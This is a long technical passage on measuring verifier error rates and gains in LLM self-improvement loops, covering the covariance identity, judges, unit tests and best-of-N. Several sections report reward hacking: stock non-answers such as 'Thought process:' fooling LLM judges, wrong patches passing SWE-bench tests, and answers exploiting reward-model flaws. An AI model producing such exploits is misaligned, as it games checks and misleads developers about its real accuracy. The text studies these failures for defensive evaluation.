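All of these measures can be misleading if the developer pools answers to different questions. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. A scorer that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Yet with equal numbers of easy and hard answers, accepting everything above 0.5 gives a TPR of 95%, an FPR of 5% and a J of 0.9, and the area under the pooled ROC curve is 0.95.

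This scorer is useless in a loop because it gives every answer to a question the same score, whether right or wrong. GRPO would get no signal from any group. Rejection fine-tuning would keep all the answers to easy questions, including the wrong ones, and discard all the answers to hard questions, including the right ones, so the model would get more practice on what it can already do.

Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore compare only pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and count how often the right one scores higher. They tested this on nine models and four sets of questions. Each model rated its confidence in its own answers, and the researchers used the ratings as weights in a vote. The table compares four ways of getting the rating. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

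| Source of the confidence rating | Calibration error | Right answer scored higher, same question | Unweighted answers needed to match 10 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| The model writes a score from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| Probability of writing 1 when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

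The best-calibrated rating was the least useful for choosing between answers. The within-question measure put all four ratings in the right order. Even the most useful rating picked the right answer in only 62.3% of pairs.

Their measure gives every pair equal weight, so problems of middling difficulty count more. With 30 answers, a problem with 15 right ones supplies 225 pairs, and a problem with only one right answer supplies 29. Someone who cares most about rare right answers should calculate the figure for each problem and then average the results, leaving out problems with only right or only wrong answers. TPR and FPR can be averaged the same way.

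### Best-of-K accuracy and Reward@K-S

Two other measures test the ranking as a self-improvement loop uses it. Best-of-K accuracy is the share of problems for which the highest-scoring of K answers is right. Because training usually keeps several answers per problem, Zeng and colleagues also use Reward@K-S, the share of problems for which the top S of K answers are all right. In the 17 × 24 example, the top answer is right but the second is wrong, so the problem counts toward best-of-8 accuracy but not toward Reward@8-2.

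Best-of-K accuracy and Reward@K-S each need a floor and a ceiling for comparison. For best-of-K accuracy, the floor is pass@1, which is the accuracy of picking at random, and the ceiling is pass@K. For Reward@K-S, a problem with c right answers among K passes under a random ranking with probability C(c, S)/C(K, S), which is 1 in 28 when K = 8, c = 2 and S = 2. The ceiling is the share of problems with at least S right answers.

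Reward@K-S can therefore change even when the verifier does not. Zeng and colleagues trained a model for nine rounds with a fixed reward that combined an answer key with a reward model. Reward@K-S kept rising on MATH although the reward model's weights never changed, so the improvement must have come from the changing answers. A developer who wants to know whether the verifier itself still separates right answers from wrong ones should also track the within-problem TPR and FPR.

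### Error rates of answer checkers

Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. Almost every answer the checkers accepted was right. Their TPRs ranged from 86% to 93% when averaged over the four mathematics collections, but only from 35% to 58% on a set of general science questions. The rejected answers included "45°", where the key had π/4, and a correct formula that the key wrote in different notation.

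Gupta and Joshi quote a precision of at least 99% for these checkers, but this figure depends on the share of tested answers that were right. If 80% were right and the TPR was 93%, a precision of 99% would allow an FPR of almost 4%.

Xu and colleagues' best-known figure is that 38.5% of the answers their checker rejected were right (87,000 out of 226,000). This is easy to mistake for the false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the checker rejected. They sampled four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, so the checker may have accepted well over 700,000 answers. If nearly all of those were right, the false negative rate would be about 10%.

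A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of software. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used checkers on answers rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. For one default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle. Xin also gives "self-validation" rates from 53.8% to 95.2% on identical inputs and compares them with an earlier report that one checker accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe the same range as acceptance rates for the rewritten answers. On either reading, these figures come from stress tests of the software, and the TPR in a real loop depends on how often the model writes its answers in the forms that cause failures.

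Answer checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that one checker in Xin's audit accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

### Unit tests and proof checkers

Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, since a faulty program can pass if no test checks the faulty behavior. Gupta and Joshi collect the main measurements. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by a factor of 80, which lowered pass@k by as much as 28.9%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that the original tests for MBPP, a similar set, accepted 15.3% of a base model's samples that more thorough tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these apparent false positives were wrong, so stricter tests are an imperfect source of gold labels.

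*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) tested the worst case by giving an attacker repeated attempts to pass the tests with a patch known to be wrong. The attacker succeeded on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. That is the share of tasks with an exploitable gap, and the FPR on ordinary wrong patches could be much lower. Adding tests doesn't always help, since 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close the gaps were defective and rejected the reference solution.

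A proof checker such as Lean is far stricter, but it certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), again according to Gupta and Joshi, lists 4,833 findings in five collections of formal problems, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings include statements that are trivially true or impossible to prove. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses software to translate ordinary answers into formal statements before trying to prove them, and reaches a precision of 84.5%.

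### Error rates of reward models and judges

Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, although there are exceptions. The table shows rates that Gupta and Joshi report from two studies, along with J and precision calculated from those rates. The first two rows come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), which used 500 competition problems. The third comes from *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026).

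| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J | Precision if 25% of answers are right | Precision if 2% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Language model judge | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 45% | 5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 91% | 38% |

The judge and the reward model have similar values of J, but on hard problems the answers the reward model accepts are right about eight times as often as those the judge accepts. The reward model's measured FPR may be too low, because the wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted and a model's natural mistakes could be harder to spot.

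Ordinary test sets also miss answers that fool a judge without attempting the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), cited by Gupta and Joshi, tested judges on single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these non-answers and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Huang and colleagues found that empty characters and garbled text easily fooled every verifier that wrote out its reasoning, while verifiers that gave a verdict directly were much more robust. A model in training may discover such answers, so it makes sense to add them to the test set and report the results on them separately.

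### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

Error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models answer mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions and then judge one another's answers without an answer key. Judges rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B had an FPR of 32% on answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% on answers from Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its J would have been only 0.17.

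The researchers attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the models made. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which judges detected. Stronger models tended to make an early error, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Problem difficulty mainly affected the TPR. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected right answers that differed from their own wrong ones. This mistake appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report a false negative rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Judges that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging, but on hard mathematics problems their balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, which corresponds to a J of 0.3.

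A judge's precision can rise even as its FPR gets worse. Suppose a weak model is right 25% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones (the FPR). Precision is 48%, so filtering raises accuracy by 23 percentage points. If a stronger model is right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts all its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, precision is 74%, but filtering raises accuracy by only 4 points.

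This evidence compares different models at one time rather than following a single model through the rounds of a loop, where the change could be smaller or larger. Answer checkers show a milder version of the pattern. Huang and colleagues measured an average TPR of 92% on answers from reasoning models, well below the figure for weaker models. Both results are good reasons to draw a new test set every few rounds.

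### Judging its own answers and those of other models

A model that judges its own answers might miss the mistakes it tends to make. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models and nine sets of problems. They compared models judging their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models in other families. The main comparison used 21 models that had been through post-training, the stage after initial training on text.

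Their main measure, verifier gain, is precision minus the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if that model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. In experiments with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, it predicted the actual improvement well.

Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from judging their own answers. They accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Across families, the gain also shrank as the two models' solutions became more similar.

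Post-training raised the average problem-solving accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%. It also lowered their gain from judging their own answers and increased their gain from judging other families' answers, which widened the difference between the two. One likely reason for the lower gain is that these models already check their work as they write, so a second check has less left to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

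Lu and colleagues conclude that judges favour solutions resembling their own. The similarity results support this, but the averages also reflect how hard the mistakes are to detect. When a strong model judges itself, it faces a strong model's mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues found hard to detect. When it judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, so some of the advantage of judging other families may come from easier mistakes. However, the DeepSeek models in the study were built on Qwen models, so some "cross-family" pairs were closely related, which could have made the measured difference too small. A fairer test for a particular self-improvement loop is to have several candidate judges mark the same answers.

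Gains were also larger on mathematics problems, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depended on factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests if they tend to be wrong about the same answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 items to nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the gold label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

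k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

which gives 2.2 for the nine. Five judges were already worth almost two votes, and with this correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

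These were judgements about language, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. The correlation could be lower for mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. But when the task was to choose the better of two responses, the panel was again worth about two independent votes.

Shared errors also affect the gold labels. If two language models both label an answer right, they may have missed the same mistake, and a third may miss it too. Xu and colleagues' two-model labels are credible mainly because people read 200 of the answers. Any test set labelled by models needs a similar check by hand, covering answers labelled wrong as well as those labelled right.

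## Calculating how much one round can gain

Before training, a developer can calculate how accurate the accepted answers will be from how often the model is right and how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers. The difference between that accuracy and the model's own is roughly what one round can gain. The formula for this difference multiplies a factor for the variation in the samples by a factor for the verifier, so the calculated gain is zero if either factor is zero.

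### The covariance identity

For a single problem, let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of u, written E[u], is then the model's accuracy on the problem. The verifier gives each answer a weight w of zero or more. In rejection fine-tuning, w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest.

1. Before weighting, accuracy is E[u].
2. Weighting makes each answer count w/E[w] times as much as before, so accuracy becomes E[wu]/E[w].
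3. The difference is (E[wu] − E[w]E[u])/E[w].
4. The numerator is the covariance of w and u, which is positive when right answers tend to get higher weights than wrong ones.

The gain from weighting is therefore

gain = Cov(w, u) / E[w].

In the earlier example, a reward model gave the two right answers to 17 × 24 scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the six wrong ones 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Using the scores as weights gives a covariance of 0.069 and an average weight of 0.475, so accuracy rises 14 points, from 25% to 39%. Accepting only the answers that score above 0.55 raises accuracy to 67%. Both methods use the same scores, so a poor choice of weights can lose much of the improvement that a good verifier makes possible.

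Reinforcement learning fits the same scheme. Song and colleagues note that when training maximises a score s with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result weights each answer by exp(s/β). With the scores above, accuracy would rise to 32% at β = 1 and to 73% at β = 0.1.

Biologists know this identity as part of Price's equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In his equation, u is a trait such as antler size and w is the number of offspring relative to the average. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the full equation adds a "transmission" term for differences between offspring and their parents. In a self-improvement loop, this term represents differences between the trained model's answers and the ones it imitated. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic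 learning* (Frank, 2025) applies the equation to a wide range of machine learning methods.

Gardner argues that the equation defines selection and was never meant to predict its course. He is answering some biologists who consider it empty, and who compare it to a footballer who, asked how the team will win, replies that it will score more goals than the other side. The identity used here is also only arithmetic, so it always holds for a given set of weighted answers, but a forecast based on it is only as good as the measured accuracy and error rates.

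### What each factor does

For a pass-or-fail verifier and a problem that the model solves with probability p, the identity becomes

gain = p(1 − p) × J / A,

where J is TPR minus FPR and A is the share of answers the verifier accepts, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

The first factor, p(1 − p), is the variance of the correctness marks, which was used earlier to measure variation in correctness. J is the average weight of the right answers minus the average weight of the wrong ones. The formula divides by A because the model trains only on the answers that remain.

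The gain is zero if either factor is zero, as in the wasted rounds described earlier. No verifier can improve a sample whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and a verifier with a J of zero leaves the share of correct answers unchanged. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that the same conditions stop progress in a simplified model of GRPO.

Song and colleagues measured gains close to zero on factual questions and suggest that the verifier adds almost nothing on them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes this as a general rule. In its experiments with invented facts, models could verify better than they generated, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training.

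When J is negative, filtering makes the answers worse. The verifier that accepted 308, the most common answer to 17 × 24, had a TPR of 0% and an FPR of 50%. The formula gives 0.1875 × (−0.5)/0.375, a loss of 25 points, which leaves no right answers. Song and colleagues point out that a verifier like this is still informative, because a developer could detect the problem with a small set of gold labels and reverse the weights.

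*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) derives a related condition from the noise in generation and in verification, and concludes that low noise in one cannot make up for extreme noise in the other. But this condition is sufficient for improvement, not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still improve. The covariance identity allows more compensation in the selection step, where a better verifier can make up for low variance, and higher variance can make up for a weaker verifier, unless one of the two is exactly zero.

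### Worked cases

The table applies the formula to six cases.

| Share right before (p) | TPR | FPR | J | Share accepted (A) | Share right after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 26% | 69% | 49 |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 11% | 8% | 7 |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 0.6 | 42% | 43% | 23 |
| 20% | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 12% | 100% | 80 |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 50% | 90% | 40 |
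| 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 10% | 0% | 0 |

The first two rows use the same verifier, which is less precise on the harder problem, as in the earlier example. Accuracy on that problem still rises eightfold, but the model would be imitating about eleven wrong answers for each right one.

The third and fourth rows have the same p and J, but the gains are 23 and 80 points. The difference is entirely due to A. Out of 100 answers, the lenient verifier keeps 42, of which 18 are right, while the strict one keeps 12, all of them right. However, with eight samples per problem, the strict verifier accepts nothing on 36% of problems with this p, compared with about 1% for the lenient one.

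Dividing by A also changes which problems gain most. With a perfect verifier, A equals p and the gain is simply 1 − p, so the hardest problems gain the most, provided that a right answer turns up at all. (At p = 1%, eight samples contain one only 8% of the time.) Once the verifier makes false positives, the gain is largest at

p = √FPR / (√TPR + √FPR),

where it equals (√TPR − √FPR) / (√TPR + √FPR). With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the maximum is 50 points, at p = 25%. This gives a quick way to judge a verifier. The language model judge described earlier, with a TPR of 83.8% and an FPR of 33.6%, could never gain more than 22 points on any problem if those rates held. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, with 60.8% and 2.0%, could gain up to 69.

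If a verifier accepts a fraction A of the samples, filtering can multiply accuracy by at most 1/A, because at best it keeps every right answer. The gain is therefore small when the verifier accepts nearly everything. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) gives an example from a product recommendation system. A larger model wrote five pieces of reasoning for each training example, and each piece was scored by how useful it was for predicting the right item. One filter kept the first piece with a positive score, but 94% of the pieces had positive scores, so the choice was close to random. Keeping the highest-scoring piece used differences between positive scores that this filter ignored, and it raised recommendation quality by 37.1% compared with the filter and by 27.1% compared with random choice.

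### Choosing between answers

Sometimes a loop keeps whichever of two answers the verifier prefers, instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the formula for this case in *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*. The choice matters only for mixed pairs, in which one answer is good and the other isn't. If a share q of pairs are mixed, and the verifier picks the good answer in a share s of them, the gain over picking at random is q(2s − 1)/2.

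For two independent answers to the same problem, q is 2p(1 − p), so the gain becomes p(1 − p)(2s − 1). This formula doesn't divide by A because the selection always keeps exactly half the answers. At p = 25%, a verifier that chooses correctly in 80% of mixed pairs produces a gain of 11 points. If no pairs are mixed, the gain is zero with any verifier.

For best-of-N with a scored verifier, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) finds that the gain is proportional to the correlation between the verifier's scores and the answers' true quality. In its simulation, a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of a perfect verifier's gain, even with 4,096 answers to choose from. The result depends on true quality rising steadily with the score, even among the highest scores. Real reward models often don't meet this condition, since the highest-scoring answers may exploit a flaw. Worst-case bounds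 for best-of-N are also much less favourable.

### Why averaging first overstates the gain

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a test has two problems, one that the model solves half the time and one that it never solves. If the verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, accuracy rises from 50% to 90% on the first problem and stays at zero on the second, so the average gain is 20 points.

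Putting the average pass@1 of 25% into the formula as p = 0.25 predicts a gain of 50 points. This is 2.5 times the actual gain, because the calculation treats variation between problems as if it were variation among the answers to each problem. When a better-than-chance verifier has the same TPR and FPR on every problem, any error from using the average is an overestimate, because accuracy after filtering rises more and more slowly as p increases.

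Checking the training data wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the loop draws the same number of answers to both problems and pools the accepted ones, 75% of the pool is right, as the wrong calculation predicts. But five-sixths of the pool comes from the first problem. A model that perfectly imitated the accepted answers to each problem would score 45% on a test that weights the two problems equally.

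It is safer to calculate the gain for each problem, or for groups of problems of similar difficulty, and then average. Each group should also have its own error rates, because the false negative rate reported earlier for the hardest quarter of problems was 49.0%. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, lowering the TPR from 90% to 51% cuts the gain from 27 points to 16, even if the FPR stays at 10%.

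### One threshold for every problem

Using the same score threshold for all problems can lose the benefit of a verifier that always scores right answers above wrong answers to the same problem. Suppose the model solves an easy problem 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. A reward model gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.7 to wrong answers on the easy problem, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the hard one.

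With a single threshold of 0.65, the verifier accepts every answer to the easy problem and none to the hard one. J is zero within each problem, so accuracy improves on neither. Yet when the two problems are pooled, accuracy rises from 50% to 80% and J is 0.6. Separate thresholds of 0.8 for the easy problem and 0.5 for the hard one would give a J of 1 on both and an average gain of 50 percentage points.

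As Gardner explains, a standard form of Price's equation splits the total covariance in a population into a part between groups and a part within them. If each problem is a group, the part within groups comes from choosing better answers, and the part between groups from choosing easier problems. A single threshold mixes the two, and in this example all of the apparent gain comes from choosing easier problems.

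*RAFT* (2023), an early method for training on the highest-scoring answers, mainly ranks answers to the same prompt because comparing scores across prompts is "meaningless". Its reward model was trained on comparisons within a prompt, and the prompt itself strongly affects the score. RAFT also allows ranking across prompts, which needs fewer samples, when the scores are comparable.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Selecting the best answer to each prompt keeps answers with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Selecting the five best answers overall instead keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

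Choosing the best answer to every problem always keeps an answer, even when none is correct. If all the answers to the fifth prompt are wrong, the model still trains on the one that scored 0.6. One solution is to keep the best answer only if it also passes a strict minimum score. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) sets this minimum using hard prompts, where false acceptances are most likely. It draws many answers to each prompt, runs a statistical test to find prompts on which the model almost never succeeds, and looks at the scores of the answers to those prompts. The minimum depends on how many answers the system draws, since the best of 20 bad answers will usually score higher than the best of five.

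Easy problems can dominate the training data even without a badly chosen threshold. With a perfect verifier and eight samples, a problem the model solves 80% of the time yields 6.4 accepted answers on average, while one it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) attributes the small gains from a plain loop with eight samples per problem to this imbalance. Limiting the number of answers kept per problem reduces the imbalance, but it can't add correct answers that the model never produced.

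### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues use the term "generation-verification gap" for the gain from weighting. They define it as the average, over problems, of the model's accuracy after the verifier weights its answers minus its accuracy before. The covariance identity gives this quantity. A developer can also measure it without training, by sampling answers, filtering them, and checking the full and filtered sets against gold labels.

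The gap depends on how much room the model has to improve. A model that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap above one percentage point, however good the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each problem, they divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which is 1 − p when the score is accuracy, and then average over problems. For a pass-or-fail verifier, the relative gap on one problem is pJ/A, the share of errors that filtering removes.

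With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the relative gap is 7% at p = 1%, 62% at p = 20% and 89% at p = 99%. It rises with the model's initial accuracy even though the verifier catches the same share of mistakes, so a higher relative gap doesn't necessarily mean better verification.

The two measures can disagree about whether filtering helps. Suppose filtering raises accuracy on one problem from 10% to 30% and lowers it on another from 90% to 80%. The gap is the average change, +5 points. The relative gains are +22% and −100%, so the relative gap is −39%. The relative measure is strongly affected by a loss on a problem the model already solved most of the time. Song and colleagues found the same pattern for a small model on Sudoku, with a gap just above zero and a negative relative gap.

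Other papers use the same name for different quantities. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy of the answer the verifier selects with that of a single sample. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) subtracts the accuracy of the selected answer from pass@k, so a large gap is bad because it means the verifier often missed a correct answer among the samples.

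Song and colleagues' gap for the eight answers to 17 × 24 is 42 points, using the reward model's scores and a threshold of 0.55. The top-scoring answer is right, so the difference Shafayat and colleagues look at is 75 points, and the gap in the third sense is zero. Published gaps are therefore comparable only when the papers use the same definition.

### From accepted answers to a trained model

The gap describes a set of answers, and the model still has to learn from them. Song and colleagues connect the two with an inequality:

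improvement ≥ gap − update error.

The update error is a limit on how far the trained model's accuracy can differ from that of the weighted answers. It is related to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. If the distance between the trained model and the weighted answers is at most 0.05, the update error is at most five points. A gap of 49 points would then guarantee an improvement of at least 44 points, but a gap of three points would not guarantee any improvement.

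The trained model can also do better than the answers it imitated. Song and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school word problems. After one round, the accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models was higher than their starting accuracy plus the gap. The strict scoring rule counted an answer only if it appeared in the required format, while a more flexible rule looked for it elsewhere in the text. The two rules gave different scores before training, but the difference disappeared after the first round because the models had learned where to put the answer.

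Learning the required answer format can look like a substantial gain. Suppose a model finds the right number in 50% of its answers but formats only 80% of those correctly. Its strict score is 40%, and learning the format could raise that to 50% without the model solving any new problems.

Comparing the improvement with the gap won't always expose this. If the verifier also uses the strict rule, it rejects right answers in the wrong format, so the gain from better formatting is already part of the measured gap. Scoring the model with the flexible rule before and after training is a more reliable check. Length can cause a similar problem when a judge scores the answers, because training may change their length and some judges prefer longer answers.

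Some of the gain may also come from the sampling temperature. If a loop samples answers at a temperature of 0.7 and the model learns to imitate them exactly, its output at temperature 1 will match its old output at 0.7. Sampling from the new model at 0.7 is then like sampling from the old one at 0.49. Less random answers are often more accurate, so the score could rise even if the verifier had chosen the answers at random.

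*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends a control that would detect this. The developer trains one model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and another on a randomly chosen answer, keeping everything else the same. Any improvement in the second model does not come from the verifier. If the first model does no better than the second, either the verifier can't tell the answers apart or the samples don't differ enough for selection to matter.

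### What the identity leaves out

The formula treats each problem separately, but training changes one set of weights that the model uses for all of them. Learning from accepted answers to one problem may help with another that the model has never solved, where the formula gives a gain of zero. It may also make the model worse at other problems. Song and colleagues accept that learning easier tasks could help with harder ones that need similar skills, but the only extra gains they saw came from formatting. The formula also covers only the problems in the training set, so a developer can find out how much of the gain carries over to new problems only by testing.

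The calculation also leaves out later rounds, when p, TPR and FPR may all have changed. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine, provided that training reproduces the accepted answers exactly and the verifier makes fresh, independent mistakes every time. On the problem that the model initially solves 1% of the time, accuracy rises to 8%, then 45%, 88% and 99%.

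Now suppose the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer. After the first round, the model writes only answers that the verifier accepts, including wrong ones. In the second round the verifier accepts everything, so J is zero and accuracy stays at 8%. Both cases have the same error rates before training and the same first-round results, so a developer has to measure the verifier again on the new model's answers to tell them apart.

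## Deciding how many answers to draw and how much to spend checking them

Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it doesn't make the verifier better at identifying the right one. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of incorrect ones. The table shows the results when a system draws N answers and picks one at random from those the verifier accepts.

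| Answers drawn (N) | At least one is right | Verifier accepts at least one | Chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 34% | 41% | 29% |
| 32 | 81% | 88% | 62% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.9% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and 19 of the 950 wrong ones. So 45 of the 64 accepted answers, or 70%, are right, which is the verifier's precision on this problem. Drawing more samples adds right and wrong answers to the accepted pool in the same proportions, so the chosen answer can never be right more than 70% of the time.

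Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the last column:

accuracy = precision × (1 − (1 − A)^N),

where A is the share of answers the verifier accepts, here 6.4%. For a single problem, accuracy never falls as N grows. False positives also do little harm at first. With eight answers, an FPR of zero would raise accuracy only from 29% to 31%, but with 100 it would raise it from 70% to 99%. Missing some right answers matters much less at large N. Halving the FPR would lift the ceiling to 83%, while a perfect TPR would lift it only to 72%.

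When rejection fine-tuning keeps every accepted answer, the ceiling is also the expected share of correct answers in the training data for that problem. Drawing more answers adds data but doesn't raise that expected share.

### The ceiling in programming tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*. They used the original unit tests for HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and expanded versions of those tests as gold labels. They sampled 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from most models.

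When a weaker model wrote the programs, a larger share of those that passed the original tests were wrong. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's pass@1, so even with unlimited attempts they couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. A subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. The true ceilings may be somewhat higher than measured because stricter tests also reject some correct programs.

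Iyengar analysed the same HumanEval programs and found an apparently opposite result. Across 17 models, the false positive rate (FPR) rose with pass@1, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong (1 minus precision), not the FPR.

Both results can be true because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes, though those mistakes are harder to catch. Precision can therefore rise even as the FPR gets worse, as it did with the language model judges described earlier.

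For reward models, Iyengar found that a badly placed threshold explained the higher FPR. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Only 9 of the 19 did so after Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed. A developer whose loop uses a reward model should therefore reset the threshold as the language model improves, which isn't possible with unit tests because they have no threshold.

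### When extra attempts do more harm than good

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a system should make when accepting a wrong program is penalized. They scored an accepted program 1 if it was correct, subtracted a penalty if it was wrong, and gave zero when no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. Smaller penalties allowed many more attempts for some models, including the Code Llama family, and the researchers could not explain why the models differed.

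The best number of attempts is finite, even though each attempt at a given problem is as good as the last, because the system solves the easy problems first. Its later attempts go to the hard ones, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In this model, each attempt is right with probability 0.87 on 58% of problems and 0.13 on the other 42%, and the tests pass every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones.

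On the first attempt, the tests pass a right answer on 56% of problems and a wrong one on 11%. On the third, they pass a right answer on another 2.8% and a wrong one on another 3.9%. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

The same shift affects a loop that keeps one accepted answer per problem. In this simple model, 16% of the loop's training answers are wrong after one attempt per problem, and 28% after unlimited attempts. A loop that keeps every accepted answer stays at 16% wrong however many answers it draws, but 78% of its training answers come from the easy problems. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that false positives also limit what a model can learn from such data, but they did not train any models to test this.

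### Why best-of-N can rise and then fall

With a scored verifier, accuracy can fall even on a single problem. Best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring answer, so with a large N the result depends on the few answers at the very top of the scale. Suppose a reward model scores a model's answers to one problem as follows:

- 20% of the answers are right and score 0.8.
- 79% are wrong and score 0.2.
- 1% are wrong but exploit a flaw in the reward model and score 0.95.

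Best-of-N picks a right answer if the sample contains at least one right answer and no exploit, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N. Accuracy is 20% with one answer and 77% with eight. It peaks at 83% with 14, then falls to 53% with 64 and 8% with 256.

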